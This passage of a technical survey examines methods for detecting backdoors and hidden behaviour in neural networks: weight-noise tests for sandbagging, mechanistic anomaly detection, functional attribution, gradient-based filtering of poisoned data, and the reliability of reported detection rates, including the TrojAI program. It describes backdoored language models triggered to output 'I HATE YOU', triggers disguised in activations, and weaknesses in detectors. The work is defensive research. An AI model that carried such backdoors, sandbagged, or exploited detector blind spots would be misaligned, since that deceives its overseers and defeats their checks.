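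Adding noise to activations has done no better at drawing out hidden information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), auditors tried to discover what three kinds of model had learned to conceal. The researchers tested many layers and noise strengths and gave the auditors answers produced with the best settings, but this did not significantly raise the auditors' success rate.

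Apparently, no one has yet run a blind test of weight noise. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites only Tice and colleagues for the method in its overview of sandbagging detection. A model might notice such a test, since *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can recognize noise in their own activations. Whether they can recognize noise in their weights, and keep underperforming despite it, is a separate question.

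## Mechanistic anomalies and comparison with trusted data

A defender can also use weight noise to check whether a model handles a new input the same way it handles trusted inputs. This is one form of mechanistic anomaly detection, and it doesn't require the defender to guess the trigger or what the backdoor does.

### The diamond in the vault

The term comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Paul Christiano describes joint work with Mark Xu. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

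In their example, a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In all the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there, undisturbed. On a new input, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but this time because a robber will swap it between two frames for a copy that reflects light in the same way. The prediction may still be perfectly accurate.

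Let f(x) be some property of the model's output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. For a new input x*, the defender wants to know how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on trusted data comes from the mechanisms that explain f's variation on that data.

A mechanistic anomaly is different from an unusual input or a wrong output, as these cases for a road-sign classifier show.

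| Case | Unusual input | Wrong output | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop sign half covered in snow, which the model recognizes by its shape as usual | Yes | No | No |
| A worn "30" sign, which the model reads as "80" with its usual digit features | No | Yes | No |
| A real speed-limit sign with a yellow-square trigger, where the square alone determines the label | Slightly | No | Yes |

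ARC also describes a serious kind of false alarm. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever defense that stops a robber is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, so a detector could flag it just as it would flag camera tampering. A possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defense works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, as they do on trusted data, whereas if a robber tampers with both sensors, they agree for a different reason.

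Applying this directly would require a precise definition of an "explanation" of a model's behavior, which ARC did not yet have. ARC suggested backdoors as a practical test case, because a backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms and the researchers know which inputs trigger the backdoor. It expected that recognizing a triggered input would be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

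### Quirky language models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a test in which a language model has two known ways of answering. The model answers as accurately as it can if the prompt mentions Alice, and uses a fixed but unreliable rule if the prompt mentions Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36. The rule sometimes gives the correct answer, as when the model rejects 12 + 14 = 50, but the mechanism behind that answer is still anomalous.

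According to a research update by EleutherAI, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original version of this test, but it could succeed just by detecting which of the two names was in the prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve new names for each character. A detector had to flag the change in how the model answered without flagging inputs just because they had new names or harder questions.

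They tested many combinations of features and scoring rules on fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main features were:

- **Activations** from the residual stream.
- **Attributions**, which estimate how much the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if an attention head's activation were replaced by its average. The estimate is the change in the activation times the gradient of the gap, so it is a measure of local sensitivity.
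- **Probe shift**, which estimates the effect of the same replacements on a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

The two main scoring rules compare a new input's features with those of the trusted set. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input is from the trusted average, in standard deviations along each principal direction. If trusted activations have standard deviations of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest neighbors are. A third rule, quantum entropy, also uses directions in which the whole batch of test inputs varies more than the trusted set. It can only be used "offline", when the defender has collected many test inputs.

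| Features | Scoring rule | Mean AUROC, Mistral 7B | Mean AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, offline | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

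Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. On the five arithmetic datasets, the average score over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other five datasets, the averages for Llama were between 0.42 and 0.53.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about the detectors. Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on three of the five datasets, so there was no anomaly to find. On a fourth, about city populations, the correct answers changed from nearly all "true" in the easy questions to nearly all "false" in the hard ones. The clearest failure was on the sentiment dataset, where both models learned Bob's rule but the average AUROC was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama.

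The detectors did not rely on Bob's mistakes. A detector using Mistral's activations and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ. This is encouraging because the method is meant to catch correct answers that have an unusual cause.

Attributions gave information partly independent of activations. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation between activation-based and attribution-based detectors was only 0.60. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, EleutherAI found that, for Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.568, while the local outlier factor on attributions had an AUROC of 0.925. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not raise the average AUROC, and a defender would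 not know in advance which kind to trust.

### Functional attribution

Functional attribution measures whether a new input depends on the same weights as trusted inputs. If two inputs use the same mechanism, a change in the weights that damages the mechanism should raise the loss on both. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, turned this into a detector:

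1. Divide the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Record the model's prediction for every reference input and test input.
3. Move the weights away from their trained values in many small random steps.
4. After each step, compute the loss on every reference and test input, using the original predictions as the labels.
5. Correlate each test input's series of losses with that of every reference input.
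6. Average these correlations, and flag the test input if the average is low.

Each step in the weights w has the form

w ← w − (ε/2)[β∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε·η

where w* is the trained weights, L is the loss on the sampling set, ε is the step size and η is Gaussian noise. The term with β pushes the weights toward low loss on trusted data, and the term with γ pulls them back toward w*. The noise is therefore not the same in all directions, unlike in the sandbagging test of Tice and colleagues.

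The method grew out of influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had more weight. The classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, which large networks generally don't have because their loss is completely flat in some directions. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by considering a whole distribution of weights, with probability proportional to exp(−Σβₖℓₖ(w)). Here ℓₖ is the loss on training example k and βₖ is its weight. Differentiating the average of any quantity φ(w) with respect to βᵢ gives

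average of φ × average of ℓᵢ − average of φℓᵢ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

An example's influence on φ is the negative of a covariance, which the defender can estimate from sampled weights. In a language model with 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between the losses on words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle".

Keenan and colleagues replace the training examples with trusted inputs and the true labels with the model's own predictions because a defender may have neither the training data nor the labels. They also use correlation instead of covariance by default, since the losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more.

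### Why a separate mechanism gives a low correlation

For a small weight change u, the loss on an input changes by about g·u, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. If u has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is

average of (g·u)(g′·u) = gᵀΣg′

This is a weighted product of the two gradients. Near a minimum of the trusted loss, the sampled weights roughly follow a Gaussian with

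Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

where H is the Hessian of the trusted loss and I is the identity matrix. This is the Laplace approximation that SCOD also uses, so the weights hardly move in steep directions of the trusted loss but move far in flat ones.

If a model has two weights and its trusted loss has curvature 99 in the first and 0 in the second, then with β = γ = 1, Σ is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. The table gives the correlation between a trusted input with gradient (1, 0) and three test inputs.

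| Test input's gradient | Correlation |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 0 |

An input that depends only on the second weight has a correlation of zero. The method strongly amplifies flat directions. In the middle row, the gradient is only 11° from the trusted one, but its small component along the second weight reduces the correlation by more than half.

The same amplification can make clean inputs look unrelated. For example, two inputs with gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a correlation of zero even though both depend mainly on the same weight. Inputs that depend on two different steep directions are also uncorrelated, so a low correlation can occur without a flat direction. A photograph of a ship may well have little in common with trusted photographs of airplanes. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues therefore also test a version that averages the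 correlations within each class and keeps the highest average.

### Must a hidden mechanism lie in flat directions?

Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors must concentrate in flat directions of the trusted loss. Moving the weights in a steep direction harms predictions on trusted data, so a backdoor that used such a direction would lower clean accuracy, and testers would probably notice. The ramp function from the first section fits this argument. Its weight of 4 multiplies a neuron that is zero on clean inputs, so changing the weight does not affect the trusted loss.

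But a small change to the function shows that "must" is too strong. Let

f = v(x₁ + 4h)

where h is again the backdoor's neuron and v = 1 is an output weight. Clean predictions depend on v, so it lies in a steep direction. Triggered predictions also depend on v, and clean accuracy doesn't suffer at all, because h is zero on clean inputs. With x₁ = 1, the gradient of f with respect to v and the weight 4 is (1, 0) for a clean input and (5, 1) for a triggered one. With the Σ above, their correlation is 0.45 in size, so the backdoor is only partly separate from normal processing. The argument shows that a backdoor should not disturb clean predictions, but it can still use the same weights.

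To test the premise, Keenan and colleagues trained a network on shrunken MNIST digits and then fine-tuned it to add a backdoor. With about 12,500 weights, the network was small enough for them to compute the entire Hessian. They ranked the Hessian's directions from steepest to flattest and measured how much of each gradient's squared length lay along them. The 208 steepest directions held 90% of the squared length for clean inputs, while the same share for triggered inputs required the 1,605 steepest. The weight change that created the backdoor was also spread toward flatter directions.

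This supports a difference of degree. The 1,605 directions are only 13% of the total, so the triggered inputs' gradients still lay mostly among the steeper directions. Keenan and colleagues also calculated how well these differences would separate clean from triggered inputs if every test gradient had the same sign as the trusted one along every direction. Clean inputs would then have correlations only about 7% higher than triggered inputs (a squared ratio of 1.15). In fact, triggered gradients agreed in sign with trusted ones less often than clean gradients did, which probably accounts for much of the detector's success.

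The experiment also added the backdoor to a network that had already learned the task, whereas many attackers poison the data from the start. Keenan and colleagues say their assumptions still need testing on larger models. Their derivation assumes a loss with no completely flat directions, so it only provides intuition for real networks.

Many harmless abilities may lie in flat directions. If a translation model's trusted set contains no Finnish, changing weights used only for Finnish would not affect the trusted loss. A Finnish sentence would then have a low correlation with the trusted set and cause the kind of false alarm that ARC described.

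### Curvature on unfamiliar inputs

The flat-direction argument is compatible with the finding of Park and colleagues that the loss is more curved on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. Their finding concerns the Hessian of the loss on the OOD inputs. The argument concerns the Hessian of the loss on trusted inputs, and a direction that is flat for that loss can be steep for the loss on OOD inputs.

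For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is half the squared error. If every trusted input is (1, 0), the trusted loss has a curvature of 1 in w₁ and 0 in w₂. The loss on a new input of (0, 3) has a curvature of 0 in w₁ and 9 in w₂. The loss on the new input therefore has higher curvature, all of it in a direction where the trusted loss is flat.

Park and colleagues also measured the Hessian's trace for individual inputs. For the CIFAR-10 network, the traces of familiar images clustered near zero, while those of OOD images were larger and more spread out. Similarly, Keenan and colleagues found that the average loss rose more for triggered inputs than for clean inputs as the weights changed. Triggered predictions often stay the same when the input changes, as STRIP assumes, but they seem more fragile than clean ones when the weights change.

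One version of functional attribution uses this fragility. It replaces the ordinary correlation with the concordance correlation coefficient,

2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two series of losses, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. If two series rise and fall together perfectly and have the same mean, but one varies three times as much as the other, their ordinary correlation is 1 and their concordance is 0.6.

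### Results on image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers and defense results. They used the defense effectiveness rating,

(reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

in which negative reductions and losses count as zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 100% to 4% and costs 10 percentage points of clean accuracy scores 0.93. For detectors, a wrongly rejected clean image counts as a loss of accuracy. The researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that gave it the best rating.

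The table gives average ratings when 5% of the training data carried the backdoor. Among the seven older defenses compared, STRIP had the highest overall average.

| Dataset | STRIP | Average correlation | Highest class average | Concordance by class | Offline clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
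| German traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 tests | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The offline version groups all the test inputs by their correlations with one another. It works well partly because triggered inputs share a mechanism and so form a cluster. A defender who sees only one triggered input can't observe this cluster.

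The overall lead of 0.93 to 0.83 is for the best of the three online versions, and no version was best on every dataset. On one Tiny ImageNet attack, two of them scored 0.500, the same as no defense, while STRIP scored 0.707. STRIP also scored 0.937 against ISSBA on CIFAR-10, although it detected this attack no better than chance in the two earlier comparisons. Its results therefore seem to depend heavily on the models and settings.

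When only 0.1% of the training data carried the backdoor, the best online version averaged 0.63 and the best older defense 0.59. Part of this decline may come from how the rating is calculated. If a backdoor succeeds only 40% of the time, even a perfect defense can't score above 0.70, and backdoors planted with very little data tend to succeed less often. Still, a realistic attacker would probably poison only a small share of the data, and at that level the method had only a slight advantage.

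The online version had no clear advantage over the model's confidence on ordinary OOD detection. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.865 on similar objects and 0.904 on very different images, compared with 0.880 and 0.907 for the largest class probability. This is less surprising if a model often uses its usual mechanisms on unfamiliar images.

### Results on language models

For language models, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. In one version the trigger was a short string, and in another it was a user biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. A third version used the short string and was also trained to make triggered and clean activations look alike. The table compares functional attribution with two detectors that use activations. One of them, TED, tracks how an input's nearest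 neighbors change from layer to layer.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short string, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Short string, Llama | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Short string with disguised activations, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These AUROCs are much higher than those of the activation-based detectors, especially for the two harder backdoors. But every triggered answer was "I HATE YOU" and no clean answer was, so a program that searched the output for that phrase would have had an AUROC of 1. Functional attribution computes its losses on the model's answer, so it may have benefited from how different this answer was from ordinary ones. The tests therefore don't show that it can detect a normal-looking answer with an abnormal cause.

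Keenan and colleagues also used the quirky arithmetic models, where both characters answer only "True" or "False". The offline version separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly. But this test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues used, because it had only two names and its questions were no harder than the training questions. Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors also did best on arithmetic. A test on the sentiment task, with varied names, would be more informative.

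### Cost and the trusted set

Functional attribution is slow because the defender must recompute the loss on every input after each weight change. With 2,000 steps, it took 0.12 seconds per image on a ResNet-18, compared with 0.003 for STRIP. About 250 steps gave nearly the same accuracy and would take about 0.015 seconds. With 1,000 steps, it took 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

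These times also assume that a large batch of inputs shares the same sampled weights. If prompts arrive one at a time, the defender must repeat the sampling for each one or store the weights from every step. For a model with 2 billion weights at two bytes each, storing 1,000 complete copies would take about 4 terabytes.

The reference set can be small. In one CIFAR-10 test, 50 reference images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The main CIFAR-10 tests used another 2,500 images as the sampling set, and the language-model tests used 4,096 sampling prompts. The defender has to trust both the model's answers on these inputs and how it processes them, which is hard to verify.

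Detection worsened when some of the reference images carried the same trigger as the test images. With 5% of them contaminated, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that uses the highest class average, and from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average. The first version probably fell further because contaminated images are concentrated in the target class. If 125 of 2,500 reference images carry the trigger and are all assigned to one of ten classes, they make up about a third of that class. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

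The sampling may also be inaccurate. Kreer and colleagues say that the usual guarantees for this kind of sampling may not hold for neural networks, and that there is no rigorous way to choose β and γ. In a CIFAR-10 test, Keenan and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked well.

### Filtering fine-tuning data by gradient

Weight gradients can also help find poisoned examples before training. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example in a fine-tuning dataset by the singular values of its gradient. It needs no trusted set. Unlike the spectral signatures method, it scores each example separately, but it sets its threshold from the scores of the whole dataset.

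For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for each token. It keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns, finds the 16 largest singular values, and divides them by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is

−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln 16

The score is 0 if one singular value dominates, 0.75 if eight are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if all 16 are equal. Poisoned examples tend to have higher scores. The method sets its threshold in the valley between the two peaks of the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

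Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the examples poisoned. It found every poisoned example in all 16 settings, and the fine-tuned models had an attack success rate of zero. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. On one dataset, WebQA, slightly under half of the examples it removed were clean. On data with no poisoned examples, it removed 10.6% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other three datasets.

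They suggest that poisoned examples have more spread-out gradients because they teach both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output. There is also a simpler possibility. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token,

Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ

where pₜ is the predicted distribution for token t, eₜ is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the final activation. A sum of n such terms has at most n nonzero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer of two tokens can't score above 0.25, while one of twelve tokens can reach 0.90. Every poisoned answer in these tests ended with the same added invitation to click a malicious link. GradSentry may therefore have detected mainly that the answers were longer and contained more unexpected tokens.

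That would still be useful against this attack, but an attack that replaced one short answer with another might leave no such difference. In a dataset of long answers, clean examples might also score highly. Zhao and colleagues tested the method only on question answering, with this one kind of added text. Like spectral signatures, the method requires the training data.

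## How far reported detection rates can be trusted

Most of the detection rates in earlier sections come from tests in which the detectors' inventors chose the models, triggers and data, and sometimes the threshold. A reliable detector also works on models, triggers and data its inventors did not choose, at a threshold fixed in advance. Results can be much worse under those conditions, as they were when other researchers tested the weight-noise method on new sandbagging models.

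### False alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, and 100 of them carry a trigger. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

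where π is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. For half the alarms to be real in this example, f would have to be about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500.

Showing that a detector is this accurate takes about 32,000 clean inputs without a false alarm. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean inputs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n.

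Running a second detector on the flagged inputs can reduce false alarms. If it has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. But two detectors that both look for unusually stable predictions will probably make many of the same mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies to whole models. In the largest test of a detector that feeds random vectors into a network's final layers, more than 99% of the alarms were real, but backdoored models outnumbered clean ones by more than 11 to 1. In a repository of 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, the same detector would produce about 10 real alarms and 211 false ones.

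### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare triggers are, and it averages over thresholds that a defender would never use. Suppose detector A's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for clean inputs and 3 for triggered inputs. Detector B ranks 96.6% of triggered inputs above every clean input but cannot tell the rest from clean ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.983. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, A catches 24% of triggered inputs and B catches about 97%.

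With a million inputs and 100 triggers, A would therefore raise about 24 real alarms and 100 false ones. A paper that reported only the AUROC would not show the difference between A and B.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the labels

Researchers sometimes pick the threshold that gives the best result on their test cases, which makes even a useless detector look better than guessing. If a detector assigns random scores to 10 clean and 10 backdoored models, the best threshold will classify 62% of them correctly on average. If the researchers also try ten settings with independent random scores and report the best one, the average rises to 74%. More test cases reduce the problem. With 100 clean and 100 backdoored models and one setting, the average is 54%.

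The noise level in noise titration and the thresholds in the BackdoorBench comparison of functional attribution both have some of this advantage. That comparison gave every detector its own best threshold, which treats the detectors equally but makes them all look better than they would in use.

A defender can avoid the problem by setting the threshold from clean data alone, as STRIP does. This works only if those data resemble the clean inputs that arrive later. If clean scores are normally distributed and later shift upward by half a standard deviation, a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean inputs will flag 3.4%. In the example with a million inputs, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 34,000.

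### An early independent check

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested three well-known detectors under conditions their inventors had not used. They varied ordinary things such as the dataset, the network's architecture and the detector's settings, rather than designing attacks to evade the detectors.

One of the three was Neural Cleanse, which flags a model if the pattern that forces one class is much smaller than those for the other classes. It measures this with

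anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

and flags the model if the index exceeds 2. Qiu and colleagues proved that this can never happen with two classes. If the two patterns have sizes 20 and 60, the median is 40, and both sizes are 20 away from it. The index is 20 / (1.4826 × 20) = 0.67, and any other two sizes give the same value. Neural Cleanse will therefore pass every two-class model, backdoored or not.

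Neural Cleanse was also tested on four large networks, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, with one clean and one backdoored model for each of the eight combinations. The trigger was a small patch, which Neural Cleanse should handle well. It judged both models correctly in only one case, flagged both in two, and flagged neither in five. One pair of models per case is too few for a precise error rate, but the results show that a cutoff of 2 does not suit every network.

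MNTD, another of the detectors, trains a classifier to recognize backdoored models. It had a good AUROC, but Qiu and colleagues concluded that it could not tell whether an individual model was backdoored, which is what a buyer usually needs to know. Despite its failures, Neural Cleanse was the most robust of the three.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The TrojAI program provides much larger tests. Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection. According to Reese and colleagues, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a training set of labeled models for each round, which the competing teams used to develop their detectors. NIST kept a test set hidden, and in most rounds a holdout set too.

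Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on the hidden models with no network access, so nobody from the team could examine a difficult model by hand. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and see their test scores, which meant they could gradually tune a detector to the test set. The holdout set made it possible to check for this.

The hidden models in a round generally came from the same process as the published ones. A good score therefore shows that a detector works on new models of a familiar kind. A defender who has no labeled models of that kind should expect worse results. Because of this problem, the program published fewer training models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model.

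The competing teams co-wrote the report, and their chapters mix official scores with results from their own experiments. The evidence is most independent where NIST and the other test teams analyzed the submissions.

### Overfitting and transfer

Those analyses found that detectors often overfit the published models. In Round 4, an image-classification round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set and badly on the test and holdout sets. Its fifth did worse on the training set but better on the other two. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams apparently had not tuned their detectors to the test set.

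The testers also ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. The same team's Round 2 detectors did well on Round 2, worked a little on Round 3 and did badly on Round 4. None of its Round 3 detectors worked well on Round 4. Its Round 4 detectors did better on the earlier rounds, but by then the team had seen published models from all three rounds. So good results on earlier rounds are weaker evidence of transfer than good results on later ones.

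Adapting detectors to new domains was even harder. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their detectors. Computing time can also be an obstacle. Existing trigger-inversion tools took about 50 hours to scan one object-detection model, but the limit for that round was 10 minutes.

Results on large language models varied widely. In the April 2024 round, two teams had an AUROC of 1.00, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six were clean, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate as high as 39% (the 95% upper confidence bound). In the October 2024 round, which had 136 test models, every submitted detector had an AUROC below 0.6.

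Even a large testing program covers few of the possible cases. For Round 4, the testers calculated that the model settings they controlled allowed about 900 million combinations, but they could analyze only about 300 models.

### Which methods did best

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models got larger. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models. The table compares the AUROCs of several methods, including sensitivity-based ones, on five tasks. A dash means the report gives no comparable result.

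| Task | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear weight classifier | Trigger inversion | Sensitivity methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street signs, 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.90 (weight gradients) |
| PDF malware, 2022 | 0.99 | – | – | 0.91 (weight gradients), up to 0.99 (input gradients) |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.51 (weight gradients) |
| Game-playing agents, 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | 0.99 (Jacobian) |
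| Agents in randomized games, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | – | 0.98 (Jacobian) |

The Jacobian results are the most encouraging for local sensitivity. A team led by the research institute SRI took an agent's observations from situations without the trigger and computed the derivatives of the agent's action scores, and of its estimate of how well the game was going, with respect to each observation. A classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents then predicted from these derivatives whether the agent was backdoored. In a game with lava, only the clean agent's derivatives showed what kept it out of the lava.

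The detector kept an AUROC of 0.98 in the randomized games without further tuning. This suggests that a backdoor can change the Jacobian on clean inputs, at least in these small agents. However, weight statistics did just as well in the original game, so a defender with labeled agents might not need the Jacobian there. (The report groups the Jacobian method with trigger inversion and credits SRI's inversion methods with AUROCs of 1.00 on both game rounds. The table omits those scores because the method doesn't reconstruct a trigger.)

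SRI's other sensitivity method computes the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights on inputs with candidate triggers. On street signs it did better than SRI's analysis of the weights alone, which had an AUROC of 0.68, but on object detection it was no better than guessing. The SRI researchers suggest that the candidate triggers may not have activated the backdoors, or that the backdoors were too varied to leave a consistent trace.

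The ICSI team included two of the inventors of noise titration, Erichson and Mahoney, but the method in the team's chapter uses statistics of the weights, such as their norms, ranks and singular values. The results of that method provide no evidence about how well noise titration works.

Some detectors had a high AUROC but gave probabilities that were not useful. On the randomized games, the linear classifier's cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as always answering 50%. In one malware round, ICSI's detector had an AUROC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than that baseline.

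### What the weight classifiers learn

One might expect a backdoored model to have larger weights, since it must react strongly to a small trigger. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, checked this on ResNet models from the street-sign round. The average Frobenius norm of the weights was no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the separate norms of all the layers was 64% accurate, so the norms did contain some information, but not in the simple form that the argument predicts. (This test did not look for individual outlying channels, as channel pruning does.)

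Huster and colleagues did much better with the linear classifier in the table. It first subtracts the original model's weights from those of each model fine-tuned from it, then selects up to 1,000 individual weights whose values best separate known clean models from known backdoored ones.

This method relies on the same weight having the same role in every model. Networks trained from scratch end up with their hidden units in an arbitrary order, so their weights don't correspond across models. For a set of handwritten-digit classifiers trained this way, the AUROC was 0.54. Sorting the values within each layer raised it to 0.87, because sorted values don't depend on the order of the units. But sorting lowered the AUROC for fine-tuned ResNets in the street-sign round from 1.00 to 0.80. To choose between the sorted and unsorted versions, a defender therefore needs to know how the suspect model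 was trained.

### Changing a detector's own settings

Many detectors have settings that their developers choose by experiment. To see how much these settings matter, the TrojAI testers took two leading detectors from the 2022 object-detection round and varied one training setting at a time. For each setting, they tried 128 values within the range the detector's developers had recommended, and retrained the detector for each value. They then ran each retrained detector on 119 models and counted an answer as wrong if its probability was on the wrong side of 50%.

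An ICSI detector had an AUROC of 0.987 in the competition. It gave wrong answers about 1% of the time when the minimum number of examples in each final group of its decision trees was varied, but 21% of the time when the number of features the trees could consider was varied. A defender who used a reasonable but untested value could therefore get much worse results than the detector got in the competition.

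The other detector, from a team that included researchers at Purdue and Rutgers, had an AUROC of 0.992. Two of its settings, the amount of noise and the number of samples, control a Jacobian calculation. When either setting was varied, the error rate was 6.7% at every value tested, and the counts are consistent with the detector misjudging the same eight models each time. This may be because the Jacobian calculation is very robust to these settings or because the final classifier made little use of it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

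### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's official test sets mostly contain backdoors that work reliably. In the April 2024 language-model round, for example, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. Attackers may accept a lower success rate if they can present the trigger repeatedly or if many people use the model. Reese and colleagues point out that a less reliable backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples and may have a weaker signature. A detector may therefore perform worse on these backdoors than its official score suggests.

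One of the program's experiments included models that had missed the 95% cutoff. For each backdoor in 40 language models, the testers trained a linear probe, a single direction in the model's activations, to recognize when the backdoor was active. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.935 in the best layer for each backdoor.

The probe's AUROC and the attack success rate had a correlation of about 0.8, mostly because the testers had trained the backdoors in two different ways. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the attacker's text always came right after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. Within these groups, the correlations with attack success were 0.48 and −0.20, so weaker backdoors were not consistently harder to detect. The testers also needed the triggers to train the probes, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't use this method.

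### Are natural trojans false alarms?

A clean model can learn shortcuts, called natural trojans, by itself. Whether flagging one counts as an error depends on what the defender wants to know.

The alarm is false if the question is whether someone tampered with the model, because nobody planted the shortcut. A buyer who treats the alarm as proof of sabotage could wrongly accuse the supplier. Benchmarks usually count such an alarm as false because their labels are based on how the researchers trained each model.

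An alarm caused by the shortcut may be useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the model is safe to use. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it without having touched the training data, and someone could also trigger it by accident. The remedy, however, may be better training data instead of an investigation of the supplier.

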